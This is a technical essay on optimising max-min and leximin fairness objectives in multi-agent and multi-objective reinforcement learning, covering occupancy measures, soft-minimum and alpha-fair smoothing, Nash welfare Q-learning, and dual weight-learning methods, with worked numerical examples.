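# Optimizing max-min and leximin fairness objectives in multi-agent reinforcement learning

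## Why ordinary reinforcement learning cannot maximise the minimum

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent usually receives a single number as its reward at each step and learns to maximise the sum of those numbers. But many decisions given to such agents affect several parties. For example, a base station divides a mobile network's capacity among phones, and a traffic controller holds traffic on some roads so that traffic on others can move. The total reward doesn't show how each party fared. Maximin and leximin objectives take this distribution into account. A maximin agent tries to make the worst-off party's outcome as good as possible. A leximin agent does the same, then turns to the second worst off, and so on.

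*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary delivery company whose agent learns to maximise completed deliveries. The number of deliveries goes up, but customers in some places complain that their service has got much worse. When the engineers raise the reward for deliveries to those places, service gets worse elsewhere. The agent is working as designed, because densely packed customers are easier to serve and concentrating on them raises the total.

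### One policy, many recipients

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with a probability P(s′|s,a) that depends only on s and a. The agent receives a reward r(s,a). A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. Its return J is the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step therefore gives a return of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

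With n recipients, the single reward becomes a list r_1, …, r_n, and the policy has n returns, J_1 to J_n. A recipient can be a person, a machine or a component of the reward that somebody cares about, such as passenger comfort or speed. *Remembering to Be Fair (2023)* calls this model the multi-stakeholder Markov decision process and notes that it is functionally equivalent to the older multi-objective Markov decision process. That is why so much of the relevant work is called "multi-objective" reinforcement learning and hardly mentions people.

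The word "agent" causes some confusion here. Agarwal and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards*, call every recipient an agent, although in their model one central controller makes all the decisions, as the base station does for the phones. In other problems, such as robots sharing a warehouse, the recipients also act. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning (2023)* covers that case by letting "action" mean the joint action, the list of what every agent does at that step. The mathematics stays the same, provided one policy picks the whole list. If each agent has to choose based on its own observations, the problem is different and harder.

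A welfare function turns the n returns into one number to maximise. Suppose that an engineer can choose among four policies, which serve three people:

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Returns, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 1, 8, 9 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 | 3, 4, 7 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 3, 5, 5 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3, 3, 3 |

Option A has the highest total but leaves Chloe with 1. Maximin compares only the lowest returns, so it ranks A below B, C and D, which tie at 3, even though D is worse than C for Ana and Chloe and better for nobody. Leximin breaks the tie with the second-lowest return (4, 5 and 3 respectively), which selects C. Leximin ignores who receives each return, so it makes no difference that Ana is worst off under B and Ben under C. Fan and colleagues use "egalitarian" to mean leximin, while Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The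 Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use it for the minimum alone.

Both rules require the returns to share a scale. If an engineer doubles all of Ben's rewards, his return under policy C rises from 3 to 6 and he no longer counts as the worst off, though nothing in his life has changed. Nash social welfare, the product of the returns, avoids this problem because doubling Ben's rewards doubles the product for every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged.

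It is hard to tune a weighted sum of the agents' returns to produce a fair result. With equal weights, returns of (10, 0) score higher than (4, 4), as Fan and colleagues note. Other weights might do better, but the right choice depends on which combinations of returns are achievable, and Park and colleagues point out that nobody knows the shape of that set beforehand.

### Where the Bellman equation breaks

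Nearly all of the standard algorithms rest on one equation. Let V(s) be the best return obtainable from state s onwards. Then

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

This is the Bellman optimality equation. It splits a long problem into single steps, because an agent that knows the value of every next state only has to compare the actions available in its current state. Q-learning, probably the best-known algorithm based on this equation, estimates these values from experience.

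The split works because a return is a sum of rewards. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) stress the importance of this property in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle a weighted sum of returns, because weighting the totals gives the same answer as weighting each step's rewards and then adding them up. The engineer can therefore compute one weighted reward per step and run any ordinary algorithm on it.

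The minimum over agents cannot be moved inside the sum over time steps. Suppose two agents receive rewards (3, 0) at the first step and (0, 3) at the second, with no discounting. Each agent's total is 3, so the minimum total is 3. The minimum at each step is 0, so the sum of the minima is 0. A learner that receives the per-step minimum as its reward is therefore solving a different problem, in which taking turns earns no reward.

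Changing the per-step reward does not generally make the Bellman equation hold, because the best action in a state no longer depends only on what follows from that state. Agarwal and Aggarwal give the example of a process that has given the whole resource to one user at every step but the last. Fairness now requires giving the last unit to the other user, but the current state may not record who received the earlier units, so an ordinary value function cannot take that history into account. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, conclude that for a broad class of objectives that are not sums of per-step rewards, the Bellman equation fails, the value function is not well defined, and Q-learning and related methods do not apply. *FairDICE (2025)*, which presents a method for learning fair policies from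 recorded data, gives the same reason for not using standard methods with another objective, the sum of logarithms of returns.

Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* that some of Bellman's structure survives. For a fixed policy, each recipient's return still obeys its own recursion, so *evaluating* a policy for everyone is no harder in principle than before. But the "max over a" loses its meaning, because one list of returns is often neither better nor worse than another. Feinstein and colleagues therefore replace the single best value with the set of all value functions that some policy attains, and prove that this set satisfies a Bellman equation. Unlike the ordinary Bellman equation, this one has more than one solution, including the trivial empty set, and the set of attained value functions is the largest.

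They also give an example that shows why piecing together good outcomes state by state is unsafe. There are two states, A and B, and two actions, *left* and *right*; *left* always puts a cost of 1 on the first recipient and *right* puts it on the second. Always going left from A puts all the cost on the first recipient, and always going right from B puts it all on the second. No single policy attains both outcomes, because A and B lead to some of the same states, where the policy would have to go left and right at once. In an ordinary problem, some policy is best from every starting state, but with several recipients the best policy can depend on where the process starts.

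### Counting visits instead of values

There is a way around the recursion, and most of the theory of maximin learning uses it. Instead of asking how good each state is, ask how often the policy goes there. The occupancy measure of a policy is

d(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t),

that is, the number of visits to each pair of state and action, with later visits counting for less. Multiply the visits by what each visit pays and the result is the return:

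J_i = Σ_(s,a) d(s,a) r_i(s,a).

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning (2025)* notes that the occupancy measure d is useful because it abstracts away the recursive structure of the return. All recipients share the same d and differ only in their rewards, and every J_i is linear in d.

A table of numbers d(s,a) is a possible occupancy measure if and only if its entries are non-negative and the visits balance. The visits balance when the total for each state equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Any table that meets these conditions belongs to a policy, given by π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ_a′ d(s,a′). The maximin problem therefore becomes choosing d to maximise the lowest of n linear functions, subject to linear conditions.

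Maximising the lowest return over occupancy measures d is a concave problem, so a search that improves d in small steps cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. If two occupancy measures are averaged, each recipient gets the average of its two returns. The lowest of those averages is at least the average of the two lowest returns, and it can be higher when the worst-off recipient differs between the two measures. Because the returns and constraints are linear in d, the problem reduces to a linear programme, but writing it down requires all the rewards and transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know in advance.

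The objective is no longer concave when written in terms of the policy's action probabilities. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods (2019)* proves by example that even the ordinary return for one recipient is not concave in these probabilities. Suppose that in the first state, *left* ends the game with nothing and *right* leads to a second state, where *right* gives a reward of 1 and *left* gives 0. Always going left earns 0 and always going right earns 1 (ignoring discounting again), so the average return is 1/2. A policy that averages the action probabilities goes right half the time in each state and earns only 1/4 on average. Averaging the occupancy measures and dividing as above instead gives a policy that goes right half the time in the first state and always in the second, because every visit to the second state comes from the policy that always goes right. This policy earns 1/2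 on average, the same as the average of the two original returns.

Zhang and colleagues call this situation hidden convexity. They use it to prove that a form of gradient ascent on the policy reaches the global optimum for objectives that are concave in d, even when they are not concave in the policy. However, their gradient theorem assumes that the objective is differentiable, and the minimum has a kink wherever two recipients tie for last place. Maximin solutions tend to lie at these ties, because when one recipient alone is at the bottom, shifting some benefit towards them usually raises the minimum until they catch up with another recipient.

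### Fair policies may have to be random

Park and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a one-state problem from Roijers and colleagues, who adapted it from White's 1982 work. There are two recipients and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Always taking the first action, or always taking the second, leaves one recipient with nothing. The best fixed choice is therefore the third action, which gives each recipient 1 per step.

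Let the policy take the actions with probabilities p_1, p_2 and p_3. The recipients' expected rewards per step are then 3p_1 + p_3 and 3p_2 + p_3. These add up to 3 − p_3, so the lower of the two is at most 1.5, and it reaches 1.5 only if p_3 is zero and p_1 equals p_2. The maximin policy therefore takes each of the two lopsided actions with probability 1/2 and never takes the even-handed one. With γ at 0.9, each recipient has an expected return of 15 instead of 10.

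Ordinary methods fail here whether the reward is the per-step minimum or a weighted sum. Under the per-step minimum, the three actions give rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so the agent settles on the third. Under a weighted sum, the agent never picks the third, because one of the lopsided actions is worth at least 1.5 whatever the weights. But it also has no reason to mix the two lopsided actions. They tie at equal weights, and an agent that breaks the tie by always taking the first leaves one recipient with zero.

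The geometry of occupancy measures explains why maximising the minimum can require a random policy. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning (2023)*, the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, the convex hull of the measures of the deterministic policies. A linear objective always has a maximum at a corner, which corresponds to a deterministic policy, so an agent with one reward never needs to randomise. The minimum of several linear functions can peak partway along an edge, where the policy is random. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning (2026)* makes the general point that, for concave welfare functions, random policies reach outcomes that deterministic ones cannot, so a search confined to deterministic policies may miss the fair solution.

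A deterministic policy can sometimes share rewards between recipients by taking turns. In the one-state problem, an agent that keeps track of time could alternate between the lopsided actions. Roijers and colleagues calculate that alternating beats the third action for both recipients once γ exceeds 0.5. With γ at 0.9, the returns are about 15.8 and 14.2, and the second recipient gets less because its rewards always arrive one step later. Alternation only works if the agent can choose again. Feinstein and colleagues repeat an example by Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006) in which the first action permanently determines which of two parties bears all later costs. No deterministic policy can split those costs, even with memory, but choosing the first action at random can split them in expectation. People may not accept a random choice, however. Roijers and colleagues mention medical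 treatment as a case where randomising may be inappropriate, though excluding it there can leave the worst-off recipient materially worse off.

### The minimum of expected returns and the expected minimum

The last example depends on measuring returns in expectation. Suppose a policy produces the returns (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. Each recipient expects 0.5, so the minimum of the expected returns is 0.5. But one recipient gets nothing in every run, so the expected minimum is 0. A policy that always gave each recipient 0.4 would score lower on the first measure and higher on the second. The expected minimum never exceeds the minimum of the expected returns. Fan and colleagues use a nearly identical example to argue for the expected welfare of each run, since they do not want to call a policy fair when it is unfair every time. In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*,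 Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) say that taking expectations first suits a policy whose value builds up over many runs, while scoring each run suits one that people will carry out once, such as a course of treatment. The maximin and leximin methods described below use the minimum of expected returns unless noted.

The choice also changes what an agent has to remember. Roijers and colleagues describe a state that the agent can reach with past returns of either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and where it must choose between rewards of (4, 4) and (0, 5). To maximise the lower total in each run, it should take (0, 5) after the uneven past, which gives (5, 5), and (4, 4) after the even one, which gives (7, 7). If both pasts are equally likely, the expected minimum is 6, while an agent without memory can achieve at most 5.5. Memory does not help here if the objective is the minimum of expected returns,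 because an agent without it can flip a fair coin between the two actions and give each recipient an expected 6, the same as an agent with memory. The occupancy measure works only because memory makes no difference to this objective. It records average visits, so it cannot distinguish a coin flipped at every step from one flipped once at the start, although in the one-state problem with γ = 0.9 the single flip leaves one recipient with 30 and the other with nothing. Optimising for individual runs can also be computationally harder. Fan and colleagues prove that for Nash social welfare, maximising the expected welfare of each run is hard even to approximate closely, while an efficient method exists for the welfare of expected returns.

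## Replacing the minimum with a smooth function

Many methods that don't use the Bellman equation use a policy gradient instead. The policy depends on adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network. The learner repeatedly estimates the gradient, which is the direction in θ that raises the objective fastest, and takes a small step in that direction.

The minimum is a poor objective for this procedure. Suppose three recipients have returns of 2, 3 and 10. A small change to θ can affect the minimum only through the first recipient's return, J_1, so the gradient of the minimum is the gradient of J_1. An update that raises the first recipient's return by 0.01 and lowers the second's by 0.5 counts as an improvement, and the learner doesn't use its data on the other two recipients.

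The minimum generally has no gradient where recipients tie for last place, which is where maximin solutions tend to lie. In the one-state problem with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), following the first recipient's gradient from the half-and-half solution lowers the second's return, and so lowers the minimum. Agarwal and Aggarwal suggest using sub-gradients for functions with kinks. At a tie, these are the weighted averages of the tied recipients' gradients. But a learner that follows the gradient of just one tied recipient will oscillate around the solution unless its steps shrink.

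A smooth substitute stays close to the minimum, has a gradient everywhere and gives every recipient some weight.

### The soft minimum

For a temperature τ above zero, the soft minimum of the returns is

softmin(J) = −τ ln Σ_i exp(−J_i/τ).

The lowest returns produce the largest exponentials, so they dominate the sum. To see how close this comes to the true minimum, call the lowest return m. One term of the sum equals exp(−m/τ) and the others are positive, so the sum is at least exp(−m/τ). No term is larger than that one, so the sum is at most n·exp(−m/τ). Taking logarithms and multiplying by −τ, which reverses the inequalities, gives

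m − τ ln n ≤ softmin(J) ≤ m.

The same bound limits how much the worst-off recipient can lose from smoothing. If the best achievable minimum is m*, the policy that reaches it has a soft minimum of at least m* − τ ln n. The policy that maximises the soft minimum has a soft minimum at least that high, and its lowest return is at least its soft minimum, so its worst-off recipient also gets at least m* − τ ln n. With τ at 1, the loss is at most about 1.1 for three recipients and 13.8 for a million.

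Differentiating the soft minimum with respect to J_i gives the weight

w_i = exp(−J_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(−J_j/τ).

The weights are positive and add up to 1. For returns of 2, 3 and 10 they are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0002 when τ is 1, and 0.49, 0.41 and 0.10 when τ is 5. (An adversary that sets weights to make the weighted return low, but earns a bonus of τ times their entropy for spreading them out, would choose the same ones.)

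### From weights to policy updates

By the chain rule, the gradient of any differentiable welfare function F is

∇_θ F = Σ_i (∂F/∂J_i) ∇_θ J_i,

a weighted sum of the recipients' own gradients. For the soft minimum, the weights are the w_i above. Agarwal and Aggarwal estimate each recipient's gradient with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from 1992. The learner runs the current policy for several episodes. For every action it took, it computes the change to θ that would make that action more likely, and multiplies this change by the rewards that recipient i collected from then on. It adds up the results within each episode and averages over episodes.

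The change to θ is the same for every recipient, so the learner can first combine the rewards using the weights. Each update is then an ordinary reinforcement learning update on a weighted reward. Unlike with a fixed weighted sum, the learner recalculates the weights from the current returns before the next update.

Fixed weights fail in the one-state problem, but weights that change with the returns move the learner towards an even mixture of the two lopsided actions. With γ at 0.9, a policy that takes the first action 60% of the time and the second 40% gives returns of 18 and 12. At τ = 5, the weights are 0.23 and 0.77, so the three actions are worth about 0.69, 2.31 and 1, and the learner shifts towards the second action. The weights even out as the returns do. At a half-and-half mixture, both lopsided actions are worth 1.5, and changing the mixture brings no improvement.

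Because its weights are all positive, the soft minimum also ranks policy C from the earlier table above policy D, while maximin ranks them equally. Agarwal and Aggarwal prove that maximising any function that strictly increases with every return gives a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning no other policy makes one agent better off without making another worse off. The soft minimum meets this condition, but the minimum doesn't. The soft minimum is also concave in the returns and has no kinks, which removes the obstacle to applying the global-optimum result of Zhang and colleagues to a single central policy.

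### Alpha-fairness

Network engineers have long used another smooth family to divide bandwidth. Alpha-fairness maximises Σ_i U_α(J_i), where

U_α(x) = x^(1−α)/(1−α) if α ≠ 1, and ln x if α = 1.

The gradient weight on recipient i is J_i^(−α). When α is 0, all recipients have equal weight and the objective is the sum of returns. When α is 1, the objective is the sum of their logarithms, known as proportional fairness, which ranks policies the same way as Nash social welfare. For returns of 2, 3 and 10, the weights (scaled to add up to 1) are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.11 at α = 1, and 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0003 at α = 5.

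As α grows, the objective approaches maximin. For α above 1, maximising it is the same as maximising

(Σ_i J_i^(−(α−1)))^(−1/(α−1)).

By the argument used for the soft minimum, the sum lies between m^(−(α−1)) and n times that, so the whole expression lies between m·n^(−1/(α−1)) and m. The factor n^(−1/(α−1)) tends to 1 as α grows, so the expression tends to m. Its logarithm is the soft minimum of the *logarithms* of the returns, with temperature 1/(α−1), so alpha-fairness responds to ratios between returns, while the soft minimum of the returns themselves responds to differences.

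Ratios only make sense for positive returns. At α = 1, a recipient with a return of −2 would get a weight of −0.5, so training would push that return lower. At α = 2 the weight is positive, but it is 1 for a return of −1 and only 0.01 for a return of −10, so the worse-off recipient gets less weight. A return of zero gets an infinite weight. The usual remedy is to add a positive constant ν to every return, but this changes the objective. Adding 100 to returns of 2 and 10 shrinks their ratio from 5 to about 1.08, which removes nearly all the priority for the worse-off recipient.

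Agarwal and Aggarwal tested the weighted gradient at α = 2 on a simulated base station that serves eight phones. They compared it with an ordinary policy gradient and deep Q-learning, both of which received the fairness achieved so far as their reward at each step. Only the weighted gradient did better than serving a phone at random. At α = 1 they could also compare it with the rule that real schedulers use, which serves the phone with the highest ratio of current data rate to data already received. This rule amounts to a handwritten version of the 1/J weight, and it outperformed their learners with four or six phones.

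### Nash welfare Q-learning

In 2022, Fan and colleagues kept Q-learning but aimed to maximize the expected welfare of each run instead of the welfare of expected returns. Their main example is Nash social welfare, although the algorithm accepts other welfare functions, including the alpha-fair family.

Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each state-action pair. Their version stores a list Q(s,a) of n numbers, which estimate what each recipient will get from then on. The agent also keeps a list R of each recipient's total discounted reward so far. At step t it picks the action that maximises W(R + γ^t Q(s,a)), where W is the welfare function. The choice is non-stationary, meaning the agent may act differently in the same state if the past was different.

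Fan and colleagues give an example of how much this memory can matter. One of n users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The agent must then choose one user to leave out and give 1 to each of the others. If it leaves out the user who was already rewarded, everyone ends with 1 and the Nash welfare is 1. If it leaves out anyone else, that user ends with 0 and the Nash welfare is 0. An agent without memory leaves out the right user with probability 1/n, so its expected Nash welfare is 1/n, compared with 1 for an agent with memory.

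In a simulated taxi service and a resource-gathering game, the method had the highest Nash welfare of the methods tested, including the best fixed weights found by grid search. When Fan and colleagues raised the reward for swords, one of the game's three resources, to 50, the agent with fixed weights switched from neglecting swords to neglecting gems, while the Nash agent kept gathering much the same mix.

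The theory is weaker. Fan and colleagues claim that the Q-values converge, though not that the resulting policy is optimal. Their proof relies on a lemma that each update brings any two tables of Q-values closer together, but the lemma fails near ties. Suppose one table has the values (4.01, 1) and (1, 4) for two actions, and another has (4, 1) and (1, 4.01). The tables differ by only 0.01, but maximising Nash welfare selects the first action in one and the second in the other, so the updated values for the preceding state differ by about 3γ. The proof therefore doesn't establish convergence, though the algorithm may still converge in practice.

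Fan and colleagues proposed extending the method to neural networks. The more recent work below uses neural networks, but trains them with policy gradients. It weights recipients by their expected returns from the start of the run, so the agents no longer track what each recipient has already received.

### Alpha-fair learning for several agents

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, derived a policy gradient for proportional fairness among agents that each have their own network. They tested it in CleanUp, a game in which agents eat apples that grow only while somebody keeps a river clean. Seven agents trained to maximise the total number of apples ate about 40 per episode. Two of them did the harvesting, and the Gini index (0 when everyone gets the same, close to 1 when one agent gets nearly everything) was near 0.8. When trained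 for proportional fairness, the seven ate about 120 and shared them fairly evenly.

This result does not show that fairness and the total never conflict. A policy that yields 120 apples has a higher total than one that yields 40, so the agents trained on the total had failed to find a good policy for their own objective. Xu and colleagues suggest that when agents are trained on the total, each agent's reward depends heavily on apples that others eat regardless of what it does, and that dividing by each agent's expected return reduces this interference. In a further test, agents that gave others' logarithmic returns a weight of 0.7 relative to their own ate the most apples, and agents that weighted everybody equally did worst on both measures.

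That method had no convergence proof, but *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) provides one for general α. Its objective is the average over starting states s_0 of Σ_i U_α(ν + V_i(s_0)), where V_i(s_0) is recipient i's expected return from that state. A recipient's high expected return from one starting state therefore can't simply cancel out a low one from another.

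The agents can't compute this objective for every policy they might adopt, so they improve a surrogate that they can estimate from the current policy:

L(π′) = E[ Σ_i A_i(s,a) / (ν + V_i(s_0))^α ].

Here the advantage A_i(s,a) is how much better the joint action a is for recipient i in state s than what the current policy π does on average. The states come from π and the actions from the candidate policy π′. Xu and colleagues show that moving from π to π′ raises the objective by at least L(π′) − C·D, where D measures how far the two policies differ and C is a constant. The objective is therefore guaranteed to improve whenever the surrogate L(π′) exceeds C·D.

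If all agents changed their policies at once, their improvements could cancel out. The agents therefore update one at a time, in random order, and each takes account of the new policies of those before it. The surrogate splits into one term per agent, and each agent can keep its penalised term at zero or above by leaving its policy unchanged, so the objective never falls. Xu and colleagues also prove that the policies the process approaches are Nash equilibria, where no agent can raise the shared objective by changing its policy alone. The proof uses an upper bound that is wrong as stated, because it averages advantages over the states that the old policy visits instead of those that the new one visits. The conclusion still appears to hold, since at such a point no agent has an improving action in any state.

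A Nash equilibrium can still be far from maximin, however large α is. Suppose two agents each get 5 if both go right, 2 if both go left and nothing if they differ. Both going left is an equilibrium, because if either agent switches alone, both get nothing.

The experiments used CleanUp and Common Harvest, where apples regrow only near other apples, with α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and ν at 0.1. In Common Harvest, agents trained with the two alpha-fair algorithms ate slightly more apples than agents trained with the versions that maximise the total, and had a lower Gini index. A higher α mostly gave more equal results. In CleanUp the gain in apples was minimal, and the earlier proportional-fairness method, which lacks the guarantee, seemed to do better than both new algorithms. The shaded bands on Xu and colleagues' curves show variation along a training run, not between repeated runs, so the small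 differences may be due to chance. They also don't report what the worst-off agent received, and the Gini index can fall even when that agent's return falls, as when returns go from (1, 9) to (0.9, 0.9).

### How much priority the worst off get

The parameter of a smoothed objective determines whether it puts the worst-off agent first. In the earlier example of four policies for Ana, Ben and Chloe, leximin selects C. At α = 0.5, alpha-fairness selects A, which leaves Chloe with 1. It selects B at α = 1 and α = 2, and C at α = 3. The soft minimum selects A at τ = 5, B at τ = 3 and C at τ = 1.

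By the error bound, setting τ to at most δ/ln n guarantees that a difference of δ in the lowest return outweighs any differences in the other returns. For δ = 1, this limit is 0.91 with three recipients and 0.14 with a thousand. The effect of a given τ also depends on the scale of the returns. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step gives a return of 100 instead of 10, so an unchanged τ is in effect ten times smaller.

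When α exceeds 1 in alpha-fairness, some losses to the worst-off recipient are too large for any gain to one other recipient to offset. At α = 1, halving the worst-off recipient's return from 2 to 1 is exactly offset by doubling another's from 10 to 20. At α = 2, no gain to that other recipient could offset the loss, but raising six recipients from 10 to 100 each would. To guarantee that an outcome with a 10% higher minimum scores higher whatever the other returns are, α must be at least 1 + ln n/ln 1.1, which is about 12.5 for three recipients and 73 for a thousand. The values that Xu and colleagues tried are far below this. At α = 1.5, even with three recipients, the guarantee only holds when the minimum is at least nine times higher. Their method is better described as a compromise between the total and the minimum. The inequality-aversion parameter ξ in the objective for human power raises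 the same question of how large it must be to prioritize the minimum.

Raising α or lowering τ brings back the difficulties that smoothing was meant to remove. With returns of 2 and 2.1, the soft minimum's weights are 0.52 and 0.48 at τ = 1, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at τ = 0.01. If an update at the lower τ lifts the first recipient to 2.2, nearly all the weight moves to the second. The learner is back to training on one recipient at a time, and it has to shrink its steps roughly in proportion to τ to avoid overshooting. Small errors in the estimated returns can shift the weight in the same way.

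Xu and colleagues encountered this problem at fairly low values of α. They report that performance deteriorated markedly above α = 1 because training came to depend on the agents that were learning worst, and updates became volatile when those agents failed to explore. In CleanUp at α = 1.5, one of their algorithms used a limit on policy change ten times tighter than at lower α, and the other suffered sharp drops in the number of apples. The theory is consistent with these results. When ν is 0.1, the factor α·ν^(−1−α) in the constant C rises from 100 at α = 1 to 5 million at α = 5. The guarantee that the objective never falls holds for every finite α, but close to maximin it allows only very small steps.

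## Keeping the exact minimum by training against adjustable weights

A smooth substitute gives every recipient some weight, but it also changes the objective. Another group of methods starts from the minimum itself and treats the weights as a second set of unknowns, to be found along with the policy. These methods use the identity

min_i J_i = min over w of Σ_i w_i J_i,

where the weights w_i are non-negative and add up to 1. A weighted average can't be lower than its lowest entry, and it equals that entry when all the weight is there. Maximin therefore becomes a contest over one number, the weighted return, which the policy should make high and the weights should make low.

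### The linear programme and its dual

Write c for the lowest return and μ(s) for the probability of starting in state s. In terms of the occupancy measure d, the maximin problem is to maximise c subject to

Σ_(s,a) d(s,a) r_i(s,a) ≥ c for every recipient i,

Σ_a d(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′) for every state s,

and d(s,a) ≥ 0. The first condition keeps c at or below every recipient's return. The second is the balance condition on visits.

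Every linear programme has a dual, another linear programme with one variable for each condition of the original. The two have the same optimal value. Park and colleagues derive the dual of the maximin problem, in which each recipient's condition becomes a weight w_i and each state's balance condition becomes a value v(s). The dual is to minimise Σ_s μ(s) v(s) subject to

v(s) ≥ Σ_i w_i r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a,

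with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1.

For any fixed w, the smallest v that meets these conditions is the ordinary optimal value function for the weighted reward Σ_i w_i r_i. So the dual amounts to minimising L(w), the highest weighted return that any policy can achieve under the weights w. The Bellman equation, which fails for the minimum, works for L(w), because the weights stay the same throughout a run. Since the two programmes have the same optimal value,

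max over π of min over w of Σ_i w_i J_i = min over w of max over π of Σ_i w_i J_i.

L(w) is also convex, so small downhill steps can find its global minimum. Each policy's weighted return is a linear function of w. L(w) is the maximum of these functions, and a maximum of linear functions is always convex. With finitely many states and actions, its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases.

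The optimal weights identify the recipients whose returns limit the minimum. A recipient whose return is above the minimum under a maximin policy has weight zero. If the optimal weights are unique, w_i is the rate at which the best achievable minimum rises when a small amount is added to recipient i's return from outside. In the one-state problem with γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the first recipient's return raises the best minimum from 15 to 15.5, because that recipient's weight is 1/2.

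### The right weights can give the wrong policy

In that problem, L(w) is 10 times the largest of 3w_1, 3w_2 and 1. It is lowest at w = (1/2, 1/2), where it equals 15, the correct maximin value. However, running an ordinary algorithm with these weights may not produce a policy that achieves this value. The lopsided actions tie at equal weights, so the algorithm may return a policy that always takes the first one, which has a weighted return of 15 but a minimum of 0.

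Park and colleagues call this problem indeterminacy. It is common because the lowest point of L(w) tends to be one where several policies tie. The maximin policy is a particular mixture of these policies, and the weights alone don't determine the proportions.

Their remedy is an entropy bonus on the policy. The entropy of a list of probabilities p is −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Suppose that every recipient's reward includes a bonus of κ times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities in the current state. For any weights there is now exactly one best policy,

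π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/κ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s,a′)/κ),

where Q(s,a) is the weighted value of taking action a in state s, including later bonuses. When the maximin policy is an uneven mixture, the optimal weights shift slightly so that the exponentials produce approximately the right proportions.

At κ = 0.1, equal weights in the one-state problem give each lopsided action a probability of about 0.498 and the even-handed action 0.003. Each recipient gets a return of 14.98, not counting the bonus. At κ = 1, the even-handed action's probability rises to 0.23 and each recipient's return falls to 13.8.

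A small κ looks attractive for this reason, but it makes the policy very sensitive to errors in the weights. If the weights are (0.51, 0.49) instead of equal, the second recipient gets 10.6 at κ = 0.1 but only 0.07 at κ = 0.01.

### Searching for the weights with copies of the network

The algorithm that Park and colleagues published in 2024 alternated between training a Q-network (a neural network that estimates Q) on the current weighted reward and adjusting the weights to reduce L(w), which now included the entropy bonus. They had no formula for the slope of L, so the algorithm estimated it. At each update, it made 20 copies of the network and trained each for one step on a reward with slightly different weights. It then fitted a linear function to the 20 resulting estimates of L, moved the weights down that function's slope, and discarded the copies.

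They tested it on a simulated road junction where four times as many cars came from the north and south as from the east and west. Each road was a recipient, and its reward was proportional to the negative of its cars' total waiting time. The algorithm settled on average weights of 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. Its lowest return was −1,455, compared with −2,397 for deep Q-learning on the average reward and −1,837 for a Q-learner that picked actions by their lowest estimated return.

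A second test, a maze with one item of the first type and three of the second, is weaker evidence about fairness. A single policy could collect all four items, so there was no conflict between the recipients. On average, the algorithm collected 0.96 items of the first type and 2.88 of the second, while the learner trained on the average reward collected 0.76 and 2.56. This mainly shows that the algorithm learned the maze better.

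Training 20 copies used more computation than necessary, because the slope has a simple formula. A small change in the weights affects L(w) directly, and also indirectly by changing which policy is best. The indirect effect vanishes to first order because the current policy is the best for the current weights. The slope of L with respect to w_i is therefore J_i, the return of recipient i under that policy. At weights of (0.51, 0.49) and κ = 0.1, the returns are 19.3 and 10.6, so moving downhill shifts weight from the first recipient to the second. A learner that estimates each recipient's return separately already has estimates of these slopes.

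### A game between a learner and an adversary

Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, use the returns in this way. They treat the problem as a game between a learner, which chooses the policy, and an adversary, which chooses the weights. The learner tries to raise, and the adversary to lower,

Σ_i w_i J_i + κ H(π) − τ H(w).

Here H(π) is the expected discounted sum of the policy's entropies along a run, and H(w) is the entropy of the weights. (Byeon and colleagues write τ for κ and τ_w for τ.)

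The term τH(w) rewards the adversary for spreading out the weights. Without it, the adversary's best reply is to put all the weight on the worst-off recipient, which can make the game cycle. In the one-state problem, if the learner has no entropy bonus and faces weights of (1, 0), it learns to take the first action, which gives returns of 30 and 0. The adversary then switches to (0, 1), the learner switches to the second action, and the cycle repeats. Over many rounds each recipient averages 15, the maximin value, but each individual policy leaves one recipient with nothing.

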